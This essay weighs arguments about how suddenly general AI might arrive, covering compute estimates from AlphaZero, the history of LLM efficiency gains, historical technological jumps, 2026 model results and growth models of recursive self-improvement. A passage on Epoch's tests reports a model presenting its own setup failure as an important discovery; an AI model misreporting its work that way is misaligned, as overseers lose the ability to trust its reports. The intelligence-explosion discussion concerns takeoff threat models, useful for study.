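He measures skill in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread within a group. In a field of 100,000 to a million Go players, the best is about 4.5 standard deviations above the median. Greenblatt places a skilled player at 2 and a strongly superhuman program at 7.5, which is three beyond the best human. The program therefore has to climb 5.5 standard deviations. If it gains s standard deviations for each tenfold increase in compute, then:

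extra compute = 10^(5.5/s)

Greenblatt estimates s at 2 to 4 for AlphaZero. The formula then gives a factor between 24 and 560, and he settles on 30 to 300.

Greenblatt's evidence comes from a training run of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor. After 15 hours it played at about the level of the 1,000th-best human, and after 40 hours it was somewhat better than the best. It gained about 1.9 standard deviations from a little less than three times the compute, or slightly more than 4 per tenfold increase. Greenblatt thinks this makes progress look easier than it is. Comparing two moments within one run can mislead because developers usually lower the learning rate as a run goes on, and the network may be the wrong size for the amount of compute used. A larger version seems to have needed more compute to reach the same two levels. For AIs that are about to match top humans, he expects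 only 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. At that rate, going from the best human to three standard deviations better would take about 300 times more compute.

Byrnes could accept all these figures because his claim is about research effort, and nobody needed a new idea between hour 15 and hour 40. Greenblatt's claim is about compute. Which claim matters more depends on how much spare compute the developers have.

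If a human-level run takes 2 × 10²² operations, Byrnes's figure, it costs about $28,000 in rented chips. A run 30 to 300 times larger costs $840,000 to $8.4 million, which a good start-up could raise within months. But if the first human-level run already fills the largest existing cluster, the developers have to wait for a bigger one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, use a growth rate of 4.1-fold a year for the compute behind notable models. At that rate, a 30-fold increase takes 2.4 years and a 300-fold increase takes four. Much of the dispute about suddenness is therefore about how much compute a brain-like method needs, which nobody can settle without having the method.

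Before AlphaZero, chess and Go programs had taken many years to pass through the human range, and engines that relied on human games or rules of thumb came fairly close to the best players. Byrnes compares those engines to LLMs and AlphaGo to the new paradigm, though he calls the analogy imperfect. Greenblatt pointed out that, on this analogy, LLMs would first automate a substantial part of human work, and the new method would then overtake the best humans within a year or two, using vast computing resources. That would be a fast takeoff, but it wouldn't start in a small project with little computing power.

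The Go numbers may not apply to science or business, because a Go program can play millions of perfectly realistic practice games in which the result is always clear.

### What made LLMs cheaper to train?

Greenblatt's bottleneck depends on how quickly people can make a new learning method efficient, so the history of LLMs is an obvious test. Byrnes asked him what the efficiency gains in LLMs had consisted of. Greenblatt said that much of this was secret and that nobody understood the gains since GPT-3 very well.

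Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had cut the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. If thousands of small insights produced that gain, a brain-like method might also need thousands.

To look for the insights, Gundlach and colleagues took a small transformer, the type of network behind today's LLMs, and changed one component at a time, measuring how much more compute it needed to reach the same prediction error. Most components made less than a twofold difference. The benefits also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains gave a factor of 21.7, but together the changes achieved only 7.9 compared with an LSTM, the older kind of network that reads text word by word and keeps a running summary. After adding published estimates for three changes they hadn't tested, including better data, they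 could explain a factor of 76, which left a factor of about 290 of the 22,000 unexplained.

Varying the size of the networks revealed most of the missing gain. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the two curves to the largest models of 2017 gave the transformer an advantage of about 77-fold, and at 2023 scale the switch from LSTMs to an early transformer gave a 352-fold gain.

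The other big contribution came from correcting the advice OpenAI researchers gave developers in 2020, which was to spend extra compute mostly on larger networks. The Chinchilla study of 2022 showed that the network and its training data should grow together, and by 2023 this correction was worth a factor of 3.7. All the other improvements that Gundlach and colleagues counted gave a combined factor of 2.6. The three factors multiply to roughly 3,400 (their own total is 3,360), and the first two account for 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold gain counts equally.

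The weak point is the extrapolation from small experiments to large models. Writing for Epoch AI in early 2026, Ho largely accepted that gains depend on scale but noted that the LSTM experiments used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, while the conclusions concern models about 100,000 times larger. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that few people have studied how best to scale up an LSTM, so a well-tuned one might do better than theirs.

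If the result holds, it partly supports both sides. The transformer contributed far more than all the later refinements in the tally, so a single idea can matter as much as Byrnes's argument requires. Gundlach and colleagues describe progress as long periods of small refinements with rare jumps between them. But the transformer's advantage was modest in small experiments and became enormous only as companies built bigger machines over several years. A brain-like method whose advantage also grew with scale would look unremarkable on ten chips. Byrnes expects a method that does extraordinary things with very little compute, which none of the changes in the study did.

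### Does the history of LLMs favour a sudden arrival?

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) uses these results to compare two views of machine learning. On the first, people who try an approach soon get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow. On the second, every approach leaves room for a huge number of improvements that together take thousands of person-years to find. Byrnes holds the first view because it implies that a new paradigm would mature quickly.

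He associates that view with Paul Christiano, who expects a gradual takeoff. In 2018, Christiano thought it plausible that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given 2017's computers, data and software tools, could nearly match the best machine learning of 2017 within three years. That is 60 person-years of work for the whole field, only twice the 30 person-years that Byrnes sets as an upper limit for the final stage of developing a new paradigm.

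Byrnes estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the transformer and the 2022 correction, have improved training efficiency less than tenfold. He allows a factor of up to 3 for the mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each word. He allows at most 1.5 for five other well-known changes combined, and 2 for newer tricks. A tenfold improvement over eight years would be about 30 percent a year.

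He checked this against nanochat, a small model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019. Nanochat costs $73, around 600 times less. Byrnes splits the fall into four factors:

| Cause | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Engineering that gets more out of the chips | 2.5 |
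| Better training data | 8 |

He chose the factors so that they multiply to exactly 600. They show that his explanation can fit the total, but he measured only some of them, and a different split would fit as well. By his numbers, algorithms and engineering, the two causes that would clearly carry over to a brain-like method, contributed a factor of about 12 in seven years.

Byrnes says he has no experience training LLMs and wrote the post quickly. He raised his estimate for learning algorithms from 3–5 to 10 after readers objected to the first version. One reader listed more than a dozen techniques from recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested, including an optimiser called Muon that may be worth a factor of 2 alone. A member of the research team replied that those techniques fell outside the period the team had studied.

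The same reader noted that Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model, matched two 2023 models on a common-sense test with about a tenth of their compute. Byrnes suspects that Gopher had better data, because its training set contained about 20 times as much text from books. There is no public evidence to show which of them is right, and the example shows how hard it is to separate the effects of data from those of algorithms.

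A more serious problem is that the tenfold figure leaves out the reinforcement learning that taught LLMs to reason at length. Byrnes puts this training in a separate category because he thinks efficiency is the wrong measure for it. Another reader objected that it is an efficiency gain by any normal definition, because it lets a small model do what once took a much larger one. Epoch AI has estimated the gain from early reasoning models at roughly tenfold on some benchmarks. Ho, counting training of every kind, guesses that the compute needed for a given ability falls about tenfold every year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho finds this hard to reconcile with how similar the two models' algorithms look, and thinks better data explains much of the difference.

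If slow, steady improvement came mainly from data, Byrnes can reply that a brain-like learner wouldn't get its abilities from human examples, so developers wouldn't spend years collecting better ones. He can add that training it would take so little compute that they could run many more experiments. But a system that learns from scratch still needs something to learn from. AI companies already spend heavily on building practice environments for reinforcement learning, and a brain-like method might need richer ones.

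The history slightly supports Byrnes. Greenblatt's bottleneck requires a thousandfold gap between the first useful version and an efficient one, but later changes to the LLM learning algorithm closed a gap of perhaps tenfold. With cheap experiments, a team might close a tenfold gap within a year or two.

But the gains may have been small either because LLMs were close to their best efficiency from the start or because better algorithms exist and are very hard to find. In the second case, the same difficulty would slow a brain-like method, and closing a thousandfold gap at 30 percent a year would take 26 years. Byrnes himself says this kind of analogy isn't strong evidence either way. His account also predates most of the acceleration in LLM progress during 2026.

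### How often do technologies jump?

Other technologies offer a test that doesn't depend on how LLMs work. For its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020), AI Impacts looked for inventions that jumped ahead of the previous trend. The researchers collected candidates from their own knowledge, online searches and readers' suggestions, chose something measurable for each, and worked out its past rate of progress. They expressed each jump in years of progress at that rate. If a quantity stood at 600 units five years ago, had been growing by 2 units a year, and has now reached 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years.

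The team counted jumps of at least 10 years of progress and classed those of 100 years or more as large. They called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the jump really departed from it.

In 38 trends they found 88 jumps, which 63 separate events had produced. Only ten events caused a jump that was both large and robust. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes all ten:

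- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the giant steamship Great Eastern
- the first two transatlantic telegraph cables
- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic
- the George Washington Bridge
- the Paris Gun of the First World War
- nuclear weapons
- the first intercontinental missile
- a superconductor that worked at unusually high temperatures

The average trend had a 0.1 percent chance per year of a large, robust jump, and such jumps accounted for 14 percent of all progress. Both figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate review of 50 technologies, found big discontinuities in 12 and estimated that about 4 would pass AI Impacts' stricter tests.

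A jump of 100 years is too demanding a standard for AI, which progresses much faster than bridge building or shipbuilding. If a brain-like method did in two years what LLMs would have needed 12 years to do, that would be a ten-year jump and would fit Byrnes's scenario well. Robust jumps of at least ten years were more common, with 20 across 16 of the 38 trends.

The circumstances of past jumps are more informative than their frequency. Aeroplanes got faster gradually from 1903, but they couldn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When one did in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the best liner, and the record seemed to advance by more than 300 years of progress in a day. Anyone who had followed aircraft instead of the Atlantic record could have predicted the jump. Nuclear weapons followed less visible progress. Over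 roughly a thousand years, explosives had improved from about half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first atomic bombs had about 4,500 times its power. They depended on newly discovered physics, a huge investment and a critical mass, below which there is no chain reaction.

Byrnes's method would resemble the aeroplane if it improved for years on toy problems and then overtook LLMs. The jump would then surprise mainly people who had watched only LLMs. The method would resemble the bomb if it did nothing useful until the last component was in place. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* separately considers cases where something goes from zero to one. Jumps in an existing trend are rare, but any new ability has to appear for the first time at some point. An AI founding and running a large company with no human help would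 be such a first, even if the underlying skills had grown smoothly.

Other findings in the study make a jump in AI look less likely. Jumps were most common in single features of products, such as the size of a ship, which had 4.6 jumps per trend compared with 0.7 for everything else. General intelligence is closer to overall performance, which people try much harder to improve. Neither of the two AI trends in the study had a jump that put it ten years ahead of trend. Chess programs improved so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that Grace found a point four years ahead of trend "eye-catching". AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that began the boom in deep learning, was only a few years ahead, though there were just two years of earlier results for comparison.

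### Would a new paradigm simply continue the trend?

In May 2026, Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that even if LLMs can't become AGI, this won't delay AGI much or cause much of a break in the trend. As long as LLMs keep improving with scale, AI companies have no reason to risk switching to something else. If progress stalls, he expects them to spend a few months trying the alternatives they already know about and to find one that works. Scaling would then resume where it stopped, at about the same rate.

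Alexander estimates the wait for a new method with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. LLMs are nine years old, counting from the transformer in 2017, so the next equally important idea should take about nine more years. Modern deep learning dates from around 2010, so an idea of that size should take about 16 more. Alexander puts the chance of an idea as important as the transformer within three years at 25 percent, and gives the same chance of one as important as deep learning within five.

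His numbers follow from the usual mathematical form of the law. If a is the present age, the chance of waiting longer than t years is:

P(wait > t) = a/(a + t)

The chance that the wait is over rises to one in four at t = a/3 and to three in four at t = 3a. Counting from 2026, the dates are:

| Next idea as important as | Age in 2026 | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
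| The transformer (2017) | 9 | 2029 | 2035 | 2053 |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 2031 | 2042 | 2074 |
| The multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 | 2046 | 2085 | 2203 |

The last row uses another landmark from Alexander's list, the early layered neural network. Alexander doesn't apply the law to it because he expects AGI to still use deep learning. Byrnes thinks the brain uses a very different learning algorithm, so on his view an older starting point might be right, which would change the answer by decades.

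The law poorly predicted Alexander's own landmarks. Someone who applied it to the multi-layer perceptron in 1970 would have expected the next advance in 1973, and someone who did so in 2009 would have expected it in 2051, but it came in 2010. The rule assumes only that the present is a random moment in the life of the current paradigm, so it uses no information about neuroscience or AI. Alexander considers its dates an upper bound because the number of AI researchers is growing fast. That growth is a reason to expect new ideas sooner, but the next big idea might not lead to AGI. If there is an even chance that it does, the 25 percent chance within three years falls to about 12 percent.

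Past changes of paradigm in AI also count against the claim that the old rate will continue. The transformer's estimated 77-fold advantage over the LSTM in 2017 equalled about three years of growth in training compute, and that advantage then grew. AlexNet was also a few years ahead of its trend. These changes therefore look like jumps of a few years, larger than Alexander's smooth continuation and much smaller than Byrnes's leap.

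Rates of progress often change too. Grace found sharp changes in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of these at least one change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, and after the jump of 1987 it rose by 5.7 degrees a year.

Alexander also argues that a new paradigm wouldn't need the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT. Companies spent most of that time scaling up, and the big clusters now exist. This is a good reason to expect little delay, but the existing clusters also make a smooth continuation less likely if the new method needs little compute. A cluster that can put 10²⁶ operations into one training run has 5,000 times the compute that Byrnes thinks a human-level system needs. By Greenblatt's own estimate for Go, 300 times as much compute would be enough to get from a skilled human to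 far beyond the best one.

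## Could large language models reach general intelligence without a new method?

A brain-like method would matter much less if LLMs reached general intelligence first. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes wrote that LLMs would not reach superintelligence, "not soon, not ever". Since then, they have helped prove some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, but they still fail at much ordinary office work.

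### How LLMs gain ability

LLMs gain their abilities in stages. In the first, the network learns to predict text by adjusting its parameters, or weights. Predicting text well requires learning facts, grammar and much of the reasoning behind the text. Developers then train the network on examples of good answers, which it also learns to imitate.

The next stage is reinforcement learning on tasks a computer can check, such as maths problems with known answers or programs that must pass tests. Models succeeded more often when they tried several approaches, noticed mistakes and backtracked, so they learned to reason at length before answering. Developers also gave them tools for searching the web, running code and operating a computer, and began to run many copies as a team. According to Live Science, OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 used about 10,000 agents for 88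 hours, or about 100 years of continuous work by one agent.

This route is expensive. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for its September 2026 model, OpenAI credits years of research and large investments in text prediction, reinforcement learning and alignment. Byrnes believes AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on custom training data and practice environments alone. The companies need customers to pay for this, so the public can use each generation of models and see how much they have improved.

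The cost also means that only a few firms can take this route, though others follow fairly closely. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best model with freely downloadable weights did about as well on cybersecurity as the top closed models of six or seven months earlier. However, outsiders don't always see companies' strongest models, because companies can use them internally before releasing them.

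Job losses would probably be another early sign. A podcast host who interviewed Byrnes in early 2026 expected LLMs to cause mass unemployment a couple of years before any takeoff. But Byrnes expected catastrophe or utopia to come before most people lose their jobs, because he thinks the AI that could do every job will belong to the next paradigm.

### Byrnes's case that LLMs stop short

Byrnes used to say that LLMs would plateau. He withdrew the word in the interview because it implies that a system stops improving at everything, whereas even chess engines keep getting better at chess. He now says that LLMs will never match a human brain along some "axes". He also admitted that LLMs had become more powerful than he expected. The new wording is more accurate but harder to test, since a record benchmark score is evidence against it only if the benchmark measures one of those axes.

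The axis Byrnes describes most clearly is the open-ended accumulation of new knowledge. An LLM's weights hold what it learns in training, but what it discovers later goes into its context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once. Byrnes grants that an LLM on the verge of a new mathematical concept might find it, but he doubts that it could then spend months exploring the concept and build a new field on it without its weights changing. Similarly, if he spent a year developing a strange programming language in private, he would expect to use it better than a coding agent could.

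Byrnes illustrates the point with a thought experiment. Starting around 3000 BC, millions of humans invented science, technology and a global economy without outside help. He thinks millions of LLMs sealed in a box for thousands of years, with a virtual world to explore but no new training data, would not build up knowledge in that way. Nobody can run the experiment, and he accepts that an AI might be able to do enormous harm even if it would fail this test.

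Reinforcement learning could in principle take LLMs past imitation, but Byrnes considers it a thin layer on top. A long attempt at a maths problem may produce only one piece of information, whether the answer was right, whereas ordinary text gives the model something to learn from at every token. He cites a finding that if a model trained with reinforcement learning gets an answer on its first try, the same model without it can usually match that answer within a thousand tries. Reinforcement learning has therefore narrowed the choice about a thousandfold, or by about 10 bits (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Byrnes warns that such studies come from outside the leading companies and may miss their best methods.

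Even if the figure is right, 10 bits can make a large practical difference. Suppose a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time finishes once in about 38,000 tries (0.9¹⁰⁰). If training raises its reliability to 99 percent, it finishes 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), a gain of less than 14 bits. A small contribution from reinforcement learning could therefore explain much of the recent progress on long tasks without giving LLMs the kind of learning that Byrnes says they lack.

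### Can a model learn from its own work?

A reader responded to the interview by arguing that LLMs could progress from one generation to the next, even though current ones can't learn throughout life as a person does. Humanity progressed this way over thousands of years, as each generation taught the next and gave it a better starting position. In the reader's example, a million copies of a future model, Opus 9, each gather a week of experience, and their developer uses that experience to train Opus 10 a month later.

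A million weeks is about 19,000 years. If Opus 10 learned from this experience a thousand times less efficiently than a person would, it would still learn as much as a person does in 19 years. In practice it would learn less, because many of the copies would learn the same things.

Byrnes replied that this amounts to a model fine-tuning itself, meaning that it continues its training on data it has selected, and that he doesn't expect it to work. His first point was that a model can't become smarter by training on its own raw output. The mathematics supports him. Such training looks for the new probabilities q that minimise

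−Σ p(x) log q(x)

where p(x) is the probability that the model already gives to each output x. The minimum is at q = p, so with enough samples and ideal training nothing changes.

Byrnes originally predicted that the model would assign ever more probability to its most likely outputs. After another reader pointed out the result above, he concluded that his prediction holds only when developers sample at a "temperature" T below 1, which favours likely outputs. Sampling then replaces each output's probability p with one proportional to p^(1/T), and after n rounds of training the probability is proportional to p^(1/Tⁿ). At T = 0.8, a model that starts by giving two words probabilities of 60% and 40% reaches 98% and 2% after ten rounds, although it has learned nothing about which word is better.

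A more sensible scheme would have the model think about a question for a long time, write up its conclusions and train only on the write-up. Byrnes says this is "not an obviously crazy idea" and might work a little. But some of the conclusions would be wrong, and training would build those errors into the weights. The model would then reason from them and make more errors, so he expects it to get "dumber and dumber" in the long run.

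The first reader thought this would happen only if nobody checked the material. Agents doing real work could run experiments and have people review the results. Their developer could then turn the results into the equivalent of papers, textbooks and problem sets, instead of training models on the raw records.

The reader's answer is good wherever reliable checks exist. Scientists also publish mistakes, and science advances because other people find many of them. If a computer can verify each result, a developer can keep the errors out of the next model's training data, and Byrnes's downward spiral need not start. Byrnes objects that human mathematicians created their subject without computer proof checkers. This shows an ability LLMs may lack, but AI companies can use proof checkers. His argument is much stronger in fields where feedback is slow or experts disagree about what counts as success.

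Even if LLMs did learn to accumulate knowledge indefinitely, Byrnes thinks they would have to do it by keeping whatever ideas led to good results. He thinks prolonged training of that kind would wear away the friendly habits they got from imitating people and make them ruthless, so they would pose the same danger he expects from brain-like AGI.

### What the 2026 proofs show

In 2025, Byrnes gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that money had not solved. He imagined a critic replying that AI-sized budgets would surely have solved it, and answered, "Maybe! But not necessarily." On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every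 logical step. That is probably more Lean than people had ever written. Independent mathematicians confirmed the day after the announcement that the steps were valid.

LLMs also contributed to two other major results. OpenAI's September proof showed that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down and produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. On the same day as the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster released a stronger result that needs no outside force. On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper signed by Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space, a setting for geometry in infinitely many dimensions, maps some closed subspace other than zero and the whole space into itself. Claude's counterexample proves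 that some operators do not.

These results refute the claim that imitation limits LLMs to existing human knowledge. Nobody had written these proofs before, so the models could not have copied them. The ability also extends beyond mathematics. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's November model solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

Byrnes argued that a simple core of intelligence could still be undiscovered, suggesting that a problem can be hard even if its solution is short. Anthropic's proof for the invariant subspace problem fits that well, because the problem stayed open for decades and the solution takes five pages. Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a poor fit, though a shorter one may exist. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at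 a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called unreadable. If LLMs can find short answers that people missed for decades, they may also find the brain-like method before people do, whereas Byrnes expects them to be no more than useful research tools in that search.

The Riemann proof also weakens Byrnes's context-window argument about building new knowledge outside the weights. At ten tokens a line, its 17 million lines come to 170 million tokens, nearly as many as Patel thinks a person hears or reads by adulthood. A model is very unlikely to hold that much in its context window at once. Claude could still contribute to the proof because Lean stores and checks each part, so later parts can rely on it. However, the length of a machine-written proof is a poor measure of how many new concepts it contains.

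None of this shows that an LLM can direct a long project alone. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Credit for the September Navier–Stokes proof is disputed. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his and Alpöge's unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

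### A test of unfamiliar puzzles

ARC-AGI-3 tests a different ability, which is how well an AI works out what to do in unfamiliar interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, humans could solve every environment and leading models scored under 1 percent. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100 percent.

That score came from a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent, according to Mowshowitz. The adapted setup lets a model keep its reasoning from one step to the next, according to MindStudio, a software company that analysed a similar result from the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Ordinary products often allow this, so the adapted score may better reflect practical use, but it isn't directly comparable with other models' standard scores.

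Both scores are far above what models achieved in March, and they are hard to reconcile with the idea that LLMs can only repeat familiar solutions. The 30-point difference between them suggests how much a model gains from remembering what it has just worked out. The context window can supply that memory in a short puzzle, but Byrnes's objection concerns learning accumulated over months or years, which ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test. ARC Prize itself has warned that a top score doesn't prove general intelligence.

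### Work that a computer can't mark

A proof checker can check a model's proof without human judgment. Byrnes's billion-dollar company test has no such checker. Each attempt takes years, depends partly on luck and can't be repeated a million times under the same conditions. We therefore can't infer from success in mathematics how soon LLMs could pass this test.

Epoch AI tested whether models could do less ambitious work, namely its own employees' jobs. In the first round in October 2026, it gave six models 11 realistic tasks, including designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. The models had to find the relevant background and use tools, as an employee would. Graders marked the results against the standards Epoch sets for its staff, and a score of 100 percent meant Epoch could safely hand the task to the model.

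In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent on their test. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece if a person had submitted it, and the models may have met the easier requirements, so the score doesn't mean that they automated 65 percent of the work. They did better at well-defined tasks such as coding than at tasks that required judgment. Epoch dropped one basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step.

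Epoch published results for newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

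Some of the failures directly support Byrnes's worry about models that learn from their own work. In an October experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too little room to respond, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important discovery about the models' abilities. In November, the models tended to rely on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work. A company that let such models choose the training data for their successors would probably pass on some of these errors. It would need better judges than the models themselves, at least for research of this kind.

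Epoch's test is small and covers one organisation, whose staff set the standards. But a broader test, the Remote Labor Index, also shows that models fall well short of professionals. It gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges decide whether the result is at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects when the index came out, and that Claude Fable 5, the best in mid-2026, met it on 15.8 percent.

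These results are hard to reconcile with the statement by OpenAI's Greg Brockman, which Latent Space reported at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, that AGI is here. Mollick (2026) is more careful in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and says Fable 5.2 is "almost" there but remains far behind people in some important areas. His definition leaves out most whole jobs, because they also involve other people and the physical world. It also doesn't require the AI to learn a new job over time, the ability Byrnes considers decisive.

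### An AGI that is slow to learn

One participant in the June 2026 debate over sample efficiency takes a position between Byrnes and those who think LLMs will lead smoothly to superintelligence. This participant expects LLMs to become AGI without a new method as they grow from about 10 trillion parameters to a quadrillion. Reinforcement learning would make them useful across most intellectual work, even though they need far more practice than people do. This "hobbled" AGI would be slow to learn deep skills, so it would not quickly lead to superintelligence.

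The participant expects hardware for models of that size to be widely available in three to five years. The compute to train them may take longer. A hundredfold increase in parameters requires 100 times the compute if the amount of training data stays the same, and 10,000 times if the data grows in proportion. At the 4.1-fold annual growth that Gundlach and colleagues use, a 100-fold increase in compute would take a little over three years and a 10,000-fold increase six and a half.

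Needing many attempts to learn a skill would hold LLMs back much more in some kinds of work than in others. If a skill takes 10,000 attempts of an hour each, 10,000 copies can make them in an hour, and after training every copy has the skill. An AI can therefore learn coding or theorem proving quickly even if it learns little from each attempt. Extra copies help much less when each attempt takes years, as in building a company or seeing whether a policy works. A person may learn a lot from one such experience, but an LLM that needed thousands of them would have to learn from records of other people's attempts or from simulations that might be wrong.

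This view fits the evidence of 2026 better than either extreme. It explains why LLMs can solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations and still misjudge a small research project. Its weakest part is its prediction of a slow takeoff, which depends on whether AI research is more like proving theorems or running a company.

A sudden takeoff could still follow a slow-learning AGI. The same participant thinks somebody could invent a prototype of a better learning method at any time, and that developers could scale it up within a year, as they did with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks during 2025. LLMs would by then already be doing much of the intellectual work, and huge data centres would be available to run the new method.

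## Could AI that automates AI research cause a fast takeoff by itself?

Some work in AI research has results that a computer can check, such as writing code to make a training run cheaper. Other work takes judgment, such as choosing which of a hundred ideas to test for a month on the largest cluster. If AI takes over enough of both kinds of work, it can help build better AI, which then helps more. The mathematician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965. He argued that a machine better than any person at all intellectual work could also design better machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

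Automating AI research would not necessarily cause an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that even fully automated research can slow down if ideas get harder to find or another input runs short. A weak version of the loop, in which AI helps improve AI, already exists and has not caused an explosion. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent built on an LLM, which found ways to cut LLM training time by 1 percent.

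AI that automates AI research could cause a fast takeoff even without Byrnes's simple core of intelligence. In this scenario, AI research keeps getting harder, but research effort grows faster than the difficulty because AI supplies more and more of it. The process is expensive because the automated researchers need a great many chips.

Byrnes objects that an AI able to redesign itself would already be good at everything else. That may be true of a brain-like learner, but the abilities of LLMs are much more uneven. A system that can prove famous conjectures but can't be trusted with a small office project might automate most of AI research before it could do most jobs. This unevenness could also limit the consequences of automating AI research. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case in which AI rapidly improves at the narrow skills needed to improve AI, while its broader economic usefulness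 grows much more slowly.

Most of the mathematical work concerns a software intelligence explosion, which is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. Researchers hold chips fixed because new chip factories and data centres take years to build, so a very fast takeoff would have to come mainly from better software.

### The standard growth model

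The usual starting point is an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research produces new technology:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

For AI, A is algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when a given level of performance takes less compute, and dA/dt is how fast that efficiency improves. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant that sets how productive each researcher is.

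The exponent λ, which is at most 1, describes how well researchers work in parallel. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. At λ = 0.6, progress is only about 1.5 times as fast, because researchers get in each other's way and duplicate work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed staff and β = 0.5, the growth rate of efficiency falls by 29 percent each time efficiency doubles.

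Growth slows down if the number of researchers stays the same. Economists have found that steady growth in industries from farming to semiconductors has required more and more research effort.

AI changes the result because better software also supplies more researchers. Suppose AI can do all the research as well as people can, and a company devotes a fixed amount of compute, C, to running it. Doubling efficiency then doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run, so in suitable units L = CA. Substituting this into the equation gives:

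dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

The growth rate, (dA/dt)/A, is now proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises with A if λ is greater than β, that is, if λ/β exceeds 1. This ratio, called the return to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If it is above 1, each doubling of effort produces more than enough new AI labour for the next doubling.

The ratio determines whether progress accelerates, but not how quickly. Each doubling of A takes 2^−(λ−β) times as long as the one before. If the first takes a time T, an endless series of doublings takes:

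T ÷ (1 − 2^−(λ−β))

The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months. Ten doublings are roughly a thousandfold gain.

| λ | β | λ/β | Each doubling, compared with the last | Ten doublings | All doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 7% longer | 14 years | no limit |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | the same | 10 years | no limit |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 7% shorter | 7.5 years | 15 years |
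| 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 24% shorter | 3.9 years | 4.1 years |

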